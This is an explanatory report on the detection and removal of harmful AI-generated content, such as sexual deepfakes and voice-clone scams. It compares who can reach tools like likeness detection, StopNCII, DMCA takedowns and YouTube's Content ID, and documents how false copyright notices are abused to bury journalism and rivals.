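# Who gets access to tools that detect and remove harmful AI content

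## How harmful AI content is found and removed

Harmful AI content is text, sound, images or video that people make or alter with artificial intelligence and that hurts someone, such as a fake sexual video of a real person or a cloned voice that asks a grandparent for money. The best-known form is the deepfake, a realistic picture, video or recording of a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Platforms, software companies, charities and governments have built tools that find such material, take it down or show where a file came from. Most of these tools have an access rule, a condition that a person or organization must meet to use them, such as size, fame, proof of identity, payment or official approval.

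Someone with a few ordinary photographs of a person can use an AI app to make a short sexual video with that person's face in it. If this happens to a film actor, a member of parliament, a teacher with no online following and a 15-year-old pupil, what can each of them do?

The actor can enrol in likeness detection, a service through which a platform searches uploads for AI versions of a person's face or voice, and probably has lawyers to pursue any fakes it finds. If the fake uses footage from a film, the studio can also act under copyright law. The member of parliament has staff, and some platforms gave politicians early access to likeness detection. The teacher can use the ordinary report form and StopNCII.org, a free service for adults whose intimate images are circulating, but has to discover the video first, and nobody is searching for it. The pupil is probably too young for likeness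 detection but has the strongest legal protection of the four, because a realistic sexual fake of a child can count as child sexual abuse material. In Britain, the pupil can also use Report Remove, a confidential helpline run by the counselling service Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that tracks down such material.

### From upload to dispute

Others have little to act on while someone is making a deepfake, because no platform hosts the image yet and so none can remove it. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), an audit of sexual deepfakes of European parliamentarians, found web pages that pair a member's biography and ordinary photographs with a link to a "nudifier", an app that turns a clothed photo into a fake nude. A visitor can produce the image in a few clicks on their own device.

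Whether harmful content is found depends largely on where its maker posts it. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026), which argues that deepfake research prepared for the wrong threat, describes a South Korean case from August 2024 that involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims. Minors made up over 80% of the identified suspects, and the images spread mainly through encrypted group chats. Tools that search public uploads don't reach closed chats, so someone in the group has to report the images.

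Whoever finds the fake can send the platform a notice, which is a report that identifies a specific item as unlawful or against the platform's rules and asks it to act. Many victims never report the abuse. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries about sexual images that others had taken, made, stolen, shared or threatened to share without consent. Of the victims, 38.8% had reported the matter to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine, and another 30.9% had told no one.

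Platforms review notices about some kinds of harm sooner than others, and in the European Union they must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that a national regulator has approved. A reviewer or software then judges each item. This can be hard even when the person complaining is truthful. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove received 420 reports in which a child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). In 268 of them, analysts confirmed that the imagery met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material. The IWF could not have the imagery in the other 152 reports removed as criminal.

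An uploader who disagrees with a removal may appeal. US copyright law lets the uploader send a formal counter-notice asking the platform to restore the material. Removal may also not end the problem for victims. More than a month after the authorities seized one large deepfake site, Shultz still found 47 of its records through Google. But action against whole sites can work faster than single notices. Shortly before the audit appeared, the Manhattan district attorney seized eight domains, which ended the exposure of 19 members of parliament.

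### Three ways of finding a fake

Matching compares uploads with a stored reference, which may be a work, an image or a face. For copies of a known file, the reference is usually a hash, a short code computed from the file that lets companies recognise copies without sharing the file itself. Content ID, YouTube's system for rights-holders, applies matching to songs and films. Matching works only if somebody has supplied the reference. Once the IWF has the pupil's video, it can help block further uploads of that video, but the hash won't match a new fake that a classmate makes the next day. A stored face can find videos that nobody has seen before, but it will also find the actor's genuine interviews, which a person or program must then separate from the fakes.

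A deepfake detector is a model that estimates from the content alone whether AI made or altered it. The victim need not supply anything, but developers need training examples that resemble the fakes the model will meet, and these are scarce for sexual images of people such as teachers and pupils. Raza classified 438 research papers from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) dealt with face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures, and one dealt with sexual images that people make of their peers. None of the 13 widely cited test sets covers such images, partly because researchers cannot ethically share sexual pictures of real people and are not allowed to collect child abuse images at all. The true number of papers on such images is probably higher than one, because Raza sorted the papers by keyword and had limited coverage of security conferences. A detector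 built for politicians' faces might also work on a teacher's, but Raza found almost no evidence either way.

Provenance data is information attached to or hidden in a file that records where the file came from and whether AI made it. One form is the watermark, a signal hidden in AI output that a matching reader can find. Watermarking works only if the company behind the generator adds the signal before any harm occurs, the signal survives copying and editing, and the person checking has the right reader. A faker who runs a freely available model at home can leave the watermark out, so a missing watermark doesn't show whether the teacher's video is real.

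All three methods sometimes flag lawful or genuine content by mistake (a false positive) or miss a fake. Scale makes false positives a bigger problem than a detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose a platform runs a detector over 100,000 videos, of which 500 are fakes, and the detector catches 95% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 2% of the genuine videos. It flags 475 fakes and 1,990 genuine videos, so about four flags in five are wrong. The platform can require a higher score before it acts, which harms fewer uploaders of genuine videos, but it then misses more fakes, which harms the people shown in them.

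Human reviewers can't be relied on to spot AI content. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), listeners mistook AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time. IWF analysts used to recognise AI images by an overly polished look, but according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, that clue stopped working in 2025. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects tips about child sexual exploitation in the United States. According to its *Generative AI (GAI)*, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-made, while the companies that reported them had marked about 11,000. The companies did report the files, and some of the gap may come from their leaving a box on the form unticked, but investigators who need to know whether a real child is in danger still lose time.

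Knowing whether content is AI-generated matters less for some harms than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that child abuse imagery does damage even when everyone knows it is synthetic, and the same is true in the teacher's case. A fake of the actor recommending an investment, however, works only on people who believe it.

### Where access narrows

Access can narrow at several points between the fake and its removal, and different bodies control them.

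| Point of restriction | What the rule can look like | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Only large rights-holders, well-known people or adults may enrol | The platform |
| Identity papers | The applicant sends a government ID, sometimes with a video of their face | The platform |
| Price | A detector comes with a subscription, or only with a business contract | The software company |
| Legal category of the harm | There is a route for copyright or child abuse material, but none for humiliation | Legislators, and platforms through their own rules |
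| Place in the queue | Notices from approved organisations go first | Legislators and regulators in the EU, platforms elsewhere |

The legal category of a fake can give less privileged people more protection than privileged ones. A sexual fake of a pupil gets a faster and harsher response than one of an actor. Services for intimate images cover a sexual fake video of a teacher, but not one that shows the teacher fully dressed and shouting a racist insult, though the teacher may lose a job over the second video.

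Operators usually give four reasons for restricting access to these tools. People would abuse an open tool to remove criticism, rivals' content or embarrassing but genuine footage. Anyone with unlimited use of a detector could keep adjusting a fake until it went undetected. Review staff are few, so a flood of weak notices would delay urgent ones. A service that searches for faces must store face data, and people can't change their faces after a leak as they could a password.

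### Whom harmful deepfakes depict

Whether these rules give access to the people who need the tools depends on who the victims are. Systematic data on this are limited, partly because embarrassment keeps victims from reporting, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The available figures also measure different things.

**Sexual images of adults.** The most familiar claims are that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99% of the people in them are women. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* traced both claims to a 2023 report by the security firm Security Hero, which counted 95,820 videos, and accepted them. The 98% figure is less reliable because the firm searched deepfake forums, deepfake sites and popular pornography sites, where it would mostly find pornography. The 99% figure is more useful as a description of what those sites host. People on these sites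 also tend to appear in many videos. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) counted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people on a single site in November 2023, or about eleven videos per person.

In surveys, men report being targeted more often than women. Umbach and colleagues found that 8.0% of adults (9.4% of men and 6.6% of women) said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. The question covered any digital editing since the age of 18, so the figure includes crude photo montages as well as AI images. An earlier survey by Umbach, which asked specifically about deepfakes, put the figure at 1.2%, again with more men than women. These results don't refute the 99% figure, which is based on videos made for strangers to watch, whereas surveys cover only what people know has happened to them. Women also reported more harm across all the forms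 of abuse in the ten-country survey. But even 1.2% of adults is far more people than appear on any deepfake site, and most of them are presumably private individuals rather than celebrities.

Politicians are the group whose links to deepfake pornography have been counted most carefully. In July 2026 Shultz searched 160 sites known for deepfakes and similar material for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in all 27 EU countries. The search linked 138 women (one in fourteen) and nine men (about one in 500) to deepfake pornography. As a check, Shultz also searched for 100 invented names, and the only hits were for seven that happened to match real adult performers. The 138 includes matches from nudifier pages and leftover search records, so it is not a count of women in videos. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) gives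 a higher share for the United States. Audits like these need a list of names, which is easy to get for a parliament and much harder to get for a country's teachers.

The broadest estimate of how many children are victims of sexual deepfakes comes from UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026). At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes within the past year. In some of the countries, that was one child in 25. Interviewers visited nationally representative samples of households and questioned one child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or carer in each. The survey includes children who never contacted a helpline, but not those who don't know about the images. Some children may also not report the abuse when interviewed at home.

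Hotlines count the images their analysts find, which differs from the number of victims because one child can appear in many images and an image can show no real child. The IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, and girls appeared in 98% of those with a recorded age and gender (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The largest figure in circulation, more than 1.5 million reports to NCMEC in 2025 with some link to generative AI, is the least informative because 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and contained nothing that anyone could act on (NCMEC, 2026, *The Work Never Stops*). Of the rest, about 7,000 concerned users who made or possessed AI abuse material. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified children who were direct victims over 2024 and 2025 together.

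The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, lists 22,364 complaints with an AI element and losses of $893 million, $632 million of it in investment scams. These figures include scams that used chatbot-written scripts and emails, so they overstate the role of deepfakes. They also leave out victims who never realised that AI was involved, and the FBI suspects there are many. Raza calls voice-clone calls the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported loss. This is difficult to confirm because the FBI attributes only about $5 million to "distress" calls that imitate a relative in trouble, and its tables for people over 60 have no AI figures for 2023 or 2024 to compare with.

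Complaints also don't show whose face or voice the scammers used. Surfshark, a privacy-software company, classed 254 of the 768 deepfake frauds in its data as investment scams, which typically use the likeness of a celebrity or other public figure. But the company's research draws on cases that the media covered, as Surfshark (2026) explains of a related study, and the media seldom report phone scams that use a cloned voice to target families. Investment scams harm both the public figures whose likenesses they use and the people who lose money. Likeness detection helps the public figures directly, but it protects the others only if it works before they pay.

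Estimates of how common political deepfakes are depend on what they are measured against. Williams (2026), in *Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents*, reports a count by the company identifAI in which political manipulation made up 24.6% of more than 10,000 incidents since 2020. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that deepfakes drew 0.5% of all views on X, and politically harmful ones 0.1%. The Canadian figures are a better guide to how much political deepfake content voters see, though they cover only one country and public posts. They don't measure the damage a single well-timed fake can do. Raza found no documented case in the 2024 elections of a deepfake video changing a result, and the closest candidate, from Slovakia in September 2023, was an audio recording.

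## Copyright notices and their abuse

Copyright notices are still one of the easiest ways to make a platform take something down. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that American platforms apply to users around the world, sets the rules for them. The sender must own the copyright in a work or act for its owner, but platforms often don't check. People with no copyright claim use notices to suppress news reports and rivals' shops, while victims of sexual deepfakes may conclude from the ownership rule that they can't send one.

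### From notice to counter-notice

If a user uploads a pirated film, the copyright owner could in principle sue the platform as well as the user. Section 512 gives platforms a "safe harbour" from damages for users' infringements if they meet certain conditions. Hosting services and search engines must, among other things, name an agent who receives notices, close the accounts of repeat infringers, and remove or block material promptly when a valid notice arrives.

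According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a notice must include the sender's signature and contact details and identify the work and the location of the alleged copy. The sender must also state a "good faith belief" that neither the owner nor the law allows the use, confirm that the information is accurate, and swear under penalty of perjury to being the owner or the owner's agent. Senders don't need a lawyer or a registered copyright, and the office provides a sample form.

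The platform then removes the material and tells the uploader, who can accept the removal or send a counter-notice. The platform passes the counter-notice to the original sender and must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender sues the uploader first. Even if the uploader replies on the day of the removal, the material stays offline for at least two weeks, by which time interest in a news story may have faded.

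| | Sender of the notice | Uploader who sends a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| Swears under penalty of perjury | To being the owner or the owner's agent | To believing that the removal was a mistake |
| Must supply | Signature and contact details | Signature, name, address, phone number and consent to a lawsuit in a US federal court |
| Result | Prompt removal | Restoration after 10 to 14 business days if the sender doesn't sue |

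The uploader takes a bigger risk than the sender. The sender swears only to having authority to act, so wrongly claiming infringement isn't perjury. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) argues that the threat of a perjury charge makes many uploaders give up even when their material was legal. A sender can also ask a federal court for a subpoena that forces the platform to disclose who posted the material. An anonymous critic who wants an article restored has to give a name and address to the person trying to suppress it.

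Platforms have good reason to comply even when a notice looks doubtful. No law requires them to, but a platform that ignores a valid notice may lose its protection from liability and have to pay damages. If it wrongly removes something and follows the procedure, it owes the uploader nothing. Suppose that leaving an infringing video online would cost a platform $10,000 on average, and that losing a video costs it $1. Removal is then cheaper whenever the notice has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of being right. The amounts are invented, but *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports that companies said the penalties for infringement could easily put a company out of business.

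The volume of notices puts the same pressure on the largest companies. Google (2023) told a federal court that it receives takedown requests for more than 600 million web addresses a year and often has to rely on what the senders say. Most of the companies that Urban and colleagues surveyed received few enough notices for staff to read them.

### The penalty for a false notice

Section 512(f) makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something infringes liable for the resulting damages, including legal fees. Google warns senders on its web form about a company that had to pay more than $100,000 in costs and fees after it targeted lawful material. Such outcomes are rare, mainly because the misrepresentation must be made knowingly.

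The leading case began in February 2007, when Stephanie Lenz uploaded a 29-second home video of her small children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". An assistant at Universal, which enforced Prince's copyrights, recognised the song and included the video in a notice that listed more than 200 videos. YouTube removed it and told Lenz in early June. Her first counter-notice failed because she hadn't properly acknowledged the penalty of perjury. She found a lawyer who worked for free, sent a second counter-notice, got the video back in mid-July, and then sued Universal.

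In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. Fair use lets people use protected work without permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching. The court also allowed wronged uploaders to seek nominal damages without proving a financial loss. But a sender who considers fair use and sincerely reaches the wrong answer isn't liable, even if the belief is unreasonable, so an uploader has to prove what the sender actually believed. Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part, would have ruled for Lenz outright because he thought Universal knew it hadn't considered fair use and so knew it had no basis for its statement. The majority, ruling more than eight years after the upload, left that question to a jury.

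A newer ruling goes further in the senders' favour. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, posts short excerpts from recordings of city government meetings. The group sued after copyright notices temporarily shut down its YouTube channel. A federal court ruled that even an unreasonable and self-serving belief on the sender's part can support a notice, according to *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). EFF, a digital rights group that also represented Lenz, represents the journalists, so this is one side's description of the ruling. EFF plans to appeal.

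### How many notices are wrong

Outsiders can study notices only if the companies that receive them share copies. Most of the research uses Lumen, a database at Harvard that the legal scholar Wendy Seltzer founded in 2002 under the name Chilling Effects. Harvard Law School's *Shine on* explains that submission is voluntary. Only some companies take part. Google sends copies of the notices it receives whether or not it acts on them, so a notice in Lumen doesn't mean that anything was removed.

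Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter set the pattern for this research in 2006, when they combined statistics with a legal review of the claims in individual notices. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016) calls their work the long-standing gold standard. Urban's later study with Karaganis and Schofield covered a period when software sent most notices. The researchers drew a random sample from 108 million requests that Lumen received over six months, most of them about Google's web search. Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)* gives the sample as 1,800 requests from 2013. Law researchers at Berkeley checked the sample by hand.

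Every request in the sample appeared to come from an automated system, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In 4% of requests, the page targeted for removal didn't match the work named, which can happen when a system searches for a film whose title is a common word. Another 15% were unclear about which work or which copy the sender meant, and about 7% raised a question of fair use. Some senders were still targeting websites that had closed.

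People who wrote their own notices did no better. The researchers also sampled requests about Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, and 70% raised serious questions. One person sent 53% of the sampled requests, all probably invalid. Without this sender, the share falls to roughly 36%, which is still higher than for the software. Unlike the software, small senders tended to make weak legal claims, for instance over material that copyright doesn't protect.

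Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* pointed out almost at once that the 30% figure came from a sample consisting mainly of notices to Google, which had helped pay for the research, and that the press had wrongly applied it to all piracy notices. Urban and colleagues disclosed the Google gift and stated that no funder had directed the work or reviewed it before publication. The objection about the sample is fair, because Google receives far more automated notices than a typical website and its figures don't show how often notices elsewhere are wrong.

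A "questionable" request also isn't necessarily wrong. A vague request may still point to a pirated album, and a court might reject the uploader's fair use argument. Over two-thirds of the web search requests concerned torrent or file-search sites, where much of the material was presumably pirated. The one-in-25 figure is safer. Urban and colleagues scaled it up to 4.5 million mistaken requests in six months, though with a sample of 1,800 the true total could plausibly be between about 3.5 and 5.5 million.

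The study may also have missed the worst notices. Its reviewers could spot a request that named the wrong film, but they would probably have accepted one that correctly described a forged "original". The rarity of counter-notices also doesn't show that most removals are justified. The companies interviewed described the procedure as impractical and little used. According to Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report*, YouTube classed over 8% of requests made through its public web form in the first half of 2021 as deliberate abuse, yet uploaders contested only 5.2% of all requests made through the form.

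### Burying journalism and rivals

In the most common forgery, someone who dislikes an article copies it to another website, backdates the copy, and sends a notice accusing the real author of plagiarism. Shreya Tewari, a research fellow at Lumen, found nearly 34,000 notices from June 2019 to January 2022 that appeared to be attempts at this kind of abuse. Masson, a law student writing for the blog IPilogue, describes a case in which a company called UNFT News did this to Mike Burgersburg, a critic of cryptocurrencies. The false claims led to the removal of his entire blog.

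The British think tank Tax Policy Associates received a copyright notice from "Lamar Media Corporation" after publishing an article about a public relations firm on 23 November 2023. The web page that the notice listed as the original had a date 19 days before the article's in its address. *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024), by Tax Policy Associates, reports that a search of Lumen for the notice's odd phrase "completely infringing" found 180 notices with identical text from various invented "Media Corporations", a pattern that would have been hard to suspect from any single notice.

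Such campaigns have continued. The Lumen page that carries *What's Behind The Unusual DMCA Notices From "Crowdstrike"?* also describes signs of a coordinated campaign against articles about a Russian Olympian, and leaked documents about Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm that worked for scammers and convicted criminals. In 2026, after copyright notices, Google removed two stories by the trade publication Press Gazette about the gambling marketer Clickout Media from its search results. The second notice, in the name of a "DRF Corporation" that had filed more than 10,000 requests, accused Press Gazette of copying a Reddit post on a different subject. Google restored both stories after a few days, but according to *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026), it never told Press Gazette about the removals.

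A few copyright notices can close a whole account rather than remove a single page, because the law requires platforms to close the accounts of repeat infringers. The Georgian news outlet Monitori lost its entire YouTube channel in the summer of 2026 after copyright claims against three videos, one of which showed the luxury handbags of a politician's wife. OCCRP's *'I terminated this channel'* (2026) reports that people who sell such removals charge up to $5,000 to take reporting off social media. OCCRP is a network of investigative journalists that includes Monitori.

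Businesses also use notices against competitors. In a 2023 complaint, Google accused two men in Vietnam of opening at least 65 Google accounts and sending thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of which apparently belonged to rival T-shirt shops. The senders used false names and at times posed as representatives of Amazon, Elon Musk or Taylor Swift. Google suspected them of targeting another half a million addresses. It said in *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* that the fraud had harmed over 100,000 businesses' websites. That figure is probably too high, since one shop can have thousands of addresses.

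The lawsuit also shows that senders of false notices risk little. The men never responded, so in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) a federal judge in California entered a default judgment without a trial to test the evidence. The judge banned them from sending false notices and opening Google accounts. Google's complaint had asked for damages, but the company sought no money when it requested the judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. A blogger, with far less money than Google, is unlikely to get more than a ban against senders abroad.

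Google defends its system by saying that it wants to make reporting easy for rights-holders, and that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. This is plausible and doesn't contradict the cases above, because large film and music companies send so many requests that fraudulent ones can be a tiny share of the total and still hide thousands of articles.

### Mass-produced notices

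Sending false notices has become cheap. Waugh found freelancers on the marketplace Fiverr who offered removals for as little as €20 per request. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Waugh that businesses now use AI and automation to submit perhaps a thousand claims in the hope that ten succeed. Waugh also cites a second-hand estimate that 100 Google reviewers deal with more than a million requests a day. Reading them all in an eight-hour shift would leave each reviewer about three seconds per request, so software must be deciding most cases.

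It is hard to tell how fast abuse is growing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Fake DMCA takedowns Google Search*, from 2026, calls it a growing problem, but relies on the complaints its writer sees every day. Automattic, the company behind the blog host WordPress.com, has firmer numbers. It rejected 86% of the notices it received in a recent half-year, and it links the rise in rejections to AI-generated notices from monitoring services. Of the 123,211 notices it has processed since 2014, only 27% led to any removal, according to AI Productivity's *WordPress.com Rejects 86% of DMCA Notices as AI-Powered Abuse Surges*. Automattic also rejects honest notices that are incomplete, so these figures don't measure fraud. They do show that a platform can read notices and refuse the bad ones, at least when it gets thousands a year rather than a million a day.

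Enforcity, one of the services Automattic complained about, charges creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, to seek the removal of leaked material. Automattic contacted the firm repeatedly from September 2025. The firm briefly stopped sending notices in January 2026, then resumed, saying it had refined its process. Customers of such services may have real grievances, but bulk notices of this quality make reviewers more likely to distrust later ones.

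A person still has to sign an AI-written notice and is in theory liable for it. But Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns* (2024) expects few consequences for anyone who files a false one, because courts have made it steadily harder to hold people or machines accountable. The test in *Lenz* adds to the difficulty because it depends on what the sender believed, and someone who lets software send 10,000 notices unread may have formed no belief about any of them. Under the *Lenz* majority, a sender who ignores fair use altogether is liable, so an uploader could still win such a case, but would first have to find the sender and pay for the lawsuit.

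Urban and colleagues proposed shifting some of the risk by requiring senders to swear that the infringement claim itself is accurate, making it easier for uploaders to recover damages, and letting platforms restore material without the ten-day wait. These changes would not stop a sender who hides behind an invented company. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on media and technology, suggested to Waugh that anyone filing against a news outlet should have to show evidence of the copyright and that platforms should limit how many claims a sender can file at once. These measures would restrict access to the tool, but an evidence requirement would also slow down small photographers and victims of abuse.

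### Copyright as a substitute remedy

Victims of sexual images shared without consent turn to copyright because it gives them leverage over platforms, which other US law long did not. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post, but not for copyright infringement. Nearly every US state has a law against sharing intimate images without consent, but *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that these laws mainly punish the first person to share the images and don't get them removed. A site that can safely ignore a privacy complaint still has a financial reason to answer a copyright notice. On X, AI-made nudes came down far faster after copyright reports than after reports under the platform's own nudity policy, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *What does it take to get non-consensual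 nudity removed online*.

Whether a victim can send a copyright notice depends on who took the photo or video. The Copyright Office advises that someone who took a selfie probably owns the copyright and can send a notice, but someone who merely appears in a photo most likely can't. A former partner who secretly filmed the couple usually owns the copyright in the video.

A deepfake victim's copyright claim depends on which picture the maker used. If a classmate put the pupil's own selfie through a nudifier, the pupil has an arguable claim that the fake copies it. If the classmate used a school portrait, the photographer would have to complain. The teacher and the member of parliament face the same problem with official photographs, and the actor needs the studio's cooperation if the face came from a film. Some fakes may contain no recognisable part of any one photograph, so nobody has an obvious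 work to name in a notice. Someone making a false claim avoids these difficulties, because the web form accepts a ticked box as proof of ownership.

Copyright notices have drawbacks even for victims who own the picture. The platform may pass their name and contact details to the uploader, who is often the abuser. A notice can also draw attention to the images and prompt people to post them elsewhere, and it removes only the copies it lists. Many of the sites are outside the United States and face little legal risk from US courts.

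Li and colleagues collected more than 54,000 copyright notices about intimate images from Lumen, covering more than 85 million web addresses over a decade, and checked a recent set of addresses every day to see how quickly the pages disappeared. The typical page took more than 45 days to disappear from the site that hosted it, and only 5.39% were gone within 48 hours, a common benchmark for limiting the harm. Google acted much faster, removing more than half of the addresses for images that people hadn't made for sale from its search results within 48 hours, but anyone with the link could still open the page.

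These figures probably don't measure exactly how sites respond to notices, because the researchers could see requests to Google but not requests to the hosting sites. They assumed that victims usually contact the site first or at the same time. Some sites may have been slow only because nobody had notified them, while victims who had contacted a site weeks earlier waited even longer than the study shows. This problem has less effect on the finding that small sites received most of the reports about private images. That finding means that better behaviour by the largest platforms would leave much of the material online.

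Congress has since copied the DMCA's takedown procedure in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but without requiring copyright ownership. The person shown in an intimate image can demand its removal no matter who took the picture, and the platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) compares the two laws.

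## Content ID and the rights-holders admitted to it

Rights-holders must find a copy of their work before they can send a copyright notice. On YouTube, a matching system called Content ID searches for copies on behalf of film studios, record labels and other large owners, and it can block a video or redirect its income before a person has reviewed it. Content ID accounted for more than 99% of YouTube's copyright actions in 2025, but only 7,626 rights-holders had access to it.

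### How a claim works

The rights-holder uploads a reference file, such as a song or a television episode, and tells YouTube which rights it owns, in which countries, and what should happen to videos that match. Software turns the file into a fingerprint, a compact record of how the sound or picture changes over time. A simple hash may stop matching when someone trims or re-compresses a file, but a fingerprint can pick out a few seconds of a song playing under someone's voice. YouTube compares new uploads with the stored fingerprints and checks older videos again when rights-holders add references or engineers change the software.

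A match puts a claim on the video. The rights-holder has already chosen whether a claim blocks the video, takes its advertising income or only tracks its viewing figures. Rights-holders took the income in over 90% of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion by December 2024, up from the more than $9 billion it reported two years earlier, which suggests payments of about $1.5 billion a year.

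Content ID can detect a recording in a video, but it can't determine whether the uploader paid for a licence or is reviewing the song. EFF explained in a 2020 white paper that properly licensed music can still trigger a claim. Several rights-holders can also claim the same video. One ten-hour video of white noise drew six claims, one of them over less than a second of sound.

An uploader can accept the claim, dispute it, cut out the passage or change the music. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*, describes a newer option that lets creators outside the European Economic Area swap the claimed song for an AI-made instrumental. This clears the claim without anyone deciding whether it was justified.

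A dispute goes to the rights-holder that made the claim, which has 30 days to drop or uphold it. If the rights-holder doesn't answer, the claim lapses. An uploader whose dispute fails can appeal, and the rights-holder then has seven days to drop the claim or send a formal copyright removal request, which takes the video down and puts a strike on the channel. A creator who gets three strikes within 90 days can lose the channel. The uploader's last resort is a counter-notice, which adds at least ten business days. The full process can therefore take about seven weeks, though YouTube lets some uploaders of blocked videos go straight to the appeal.

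Content ID compares works, so it protects a person's face only by accident. If someone deepfakes the actor by altering a film scene, the studio's reference file may match the rest of the picture or the soundtrack. A fake that puts the actor's face on newly generated footage won't match anything, and the teacher and the pupil have no catalogue to submit. YouTube handles faces through a separate service, whose claims now appear beside Content ID claims in a creator's dashboard (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*).

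### Origins and tiers

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007. That year the media group Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over clips of Viacom programmes that users had posted, and record labels also threatened to sue. Content ID offered the big companies more than the notice procedure did, because YouTube would look for their material itself and pay them if they left the copies online. Viacom and YouTube settled in 2014.

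Small rights-holders got better tools later, and legal pressure probably helped them too. A 2019 EU directive requires large video platforms to make best efforts to keep material offline once its owner has reported it. YouTube had reserved its Copyright Match Tool for members of its Partner Program, through which established channels earn advertising income. In October 2021 it opened the tool to anyone who had sent a valid removal request. Paul Keller concluded in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* (Wolters Kluwer, 2021) that the directive had prompted the change.

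| Tool | Who may use it | What it does | Number with access | Number who used it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone logged in to YouTube | Requests the removal of particular videos | Billions | 295,531 |
| Copyright Match Tool | Partner Program members and anyone who has sent a valid removal request | Finds likely copies, and the owner decides what to do about each one | 3.1 million channels (December 2023) | 173,338 |
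| Content ID | Approved companies with large catalogues | Finds matches and blocks, tracks or takes the income automatically | 7,626 | 4,454 |

There is also an Enterprise Webform for organisations that send many removal requests. Active Content ID users made an average of about 560,000 claims each in 2025, while the average user of the web form had about nine videos removed.

To join Content ID, an applicant must own exclusive rights to a large body of material that people often upload, and have staff who can run the system. YouTube treats a record of complete and valid removal requests as the main sign that an applicant needs the tool and understands copyright. Rejected applicants can reply with more information or apply again after 90 days. YouTube also reviews existing partners and can move them to a less powerful tool. It has fewer partners now than the 9,000-plus it counted a few years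 ago, though the number of claims has grown.

Smaller labels and independent musicians can sometimes get indirect access by paying a distributor or rights-management firm that already has it. This doesn't seem to close the gap. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos to YouTube and recorded which ones drew claims. They judged the technology advanced, but 45% of the videos that should have drawn a claim got none, and the system enforced major labels' rights more effectively than independent labels'. They attribute the imbalance mainly to YouTube's access policies, which is plausible, although some small labels may have decided that the expected income wasn't worth the trouble.

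Admission to Content ID doesn't guarantee protection. TechSpot reported in 2025 that pirated films and shows, many from major studios, had drawn more than 250 million views on YouTube. Over 200,000 people had watched a copy of Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch*, which had just been released in cinemas. A YouTube spokesman replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the previous year, a figure that doesn't measure how much the system misses.

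### What the dispute figures show

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of them, or about 12.8 million, and won 67% of those disputes, so rights-holders gave up about 8.7 million claims.

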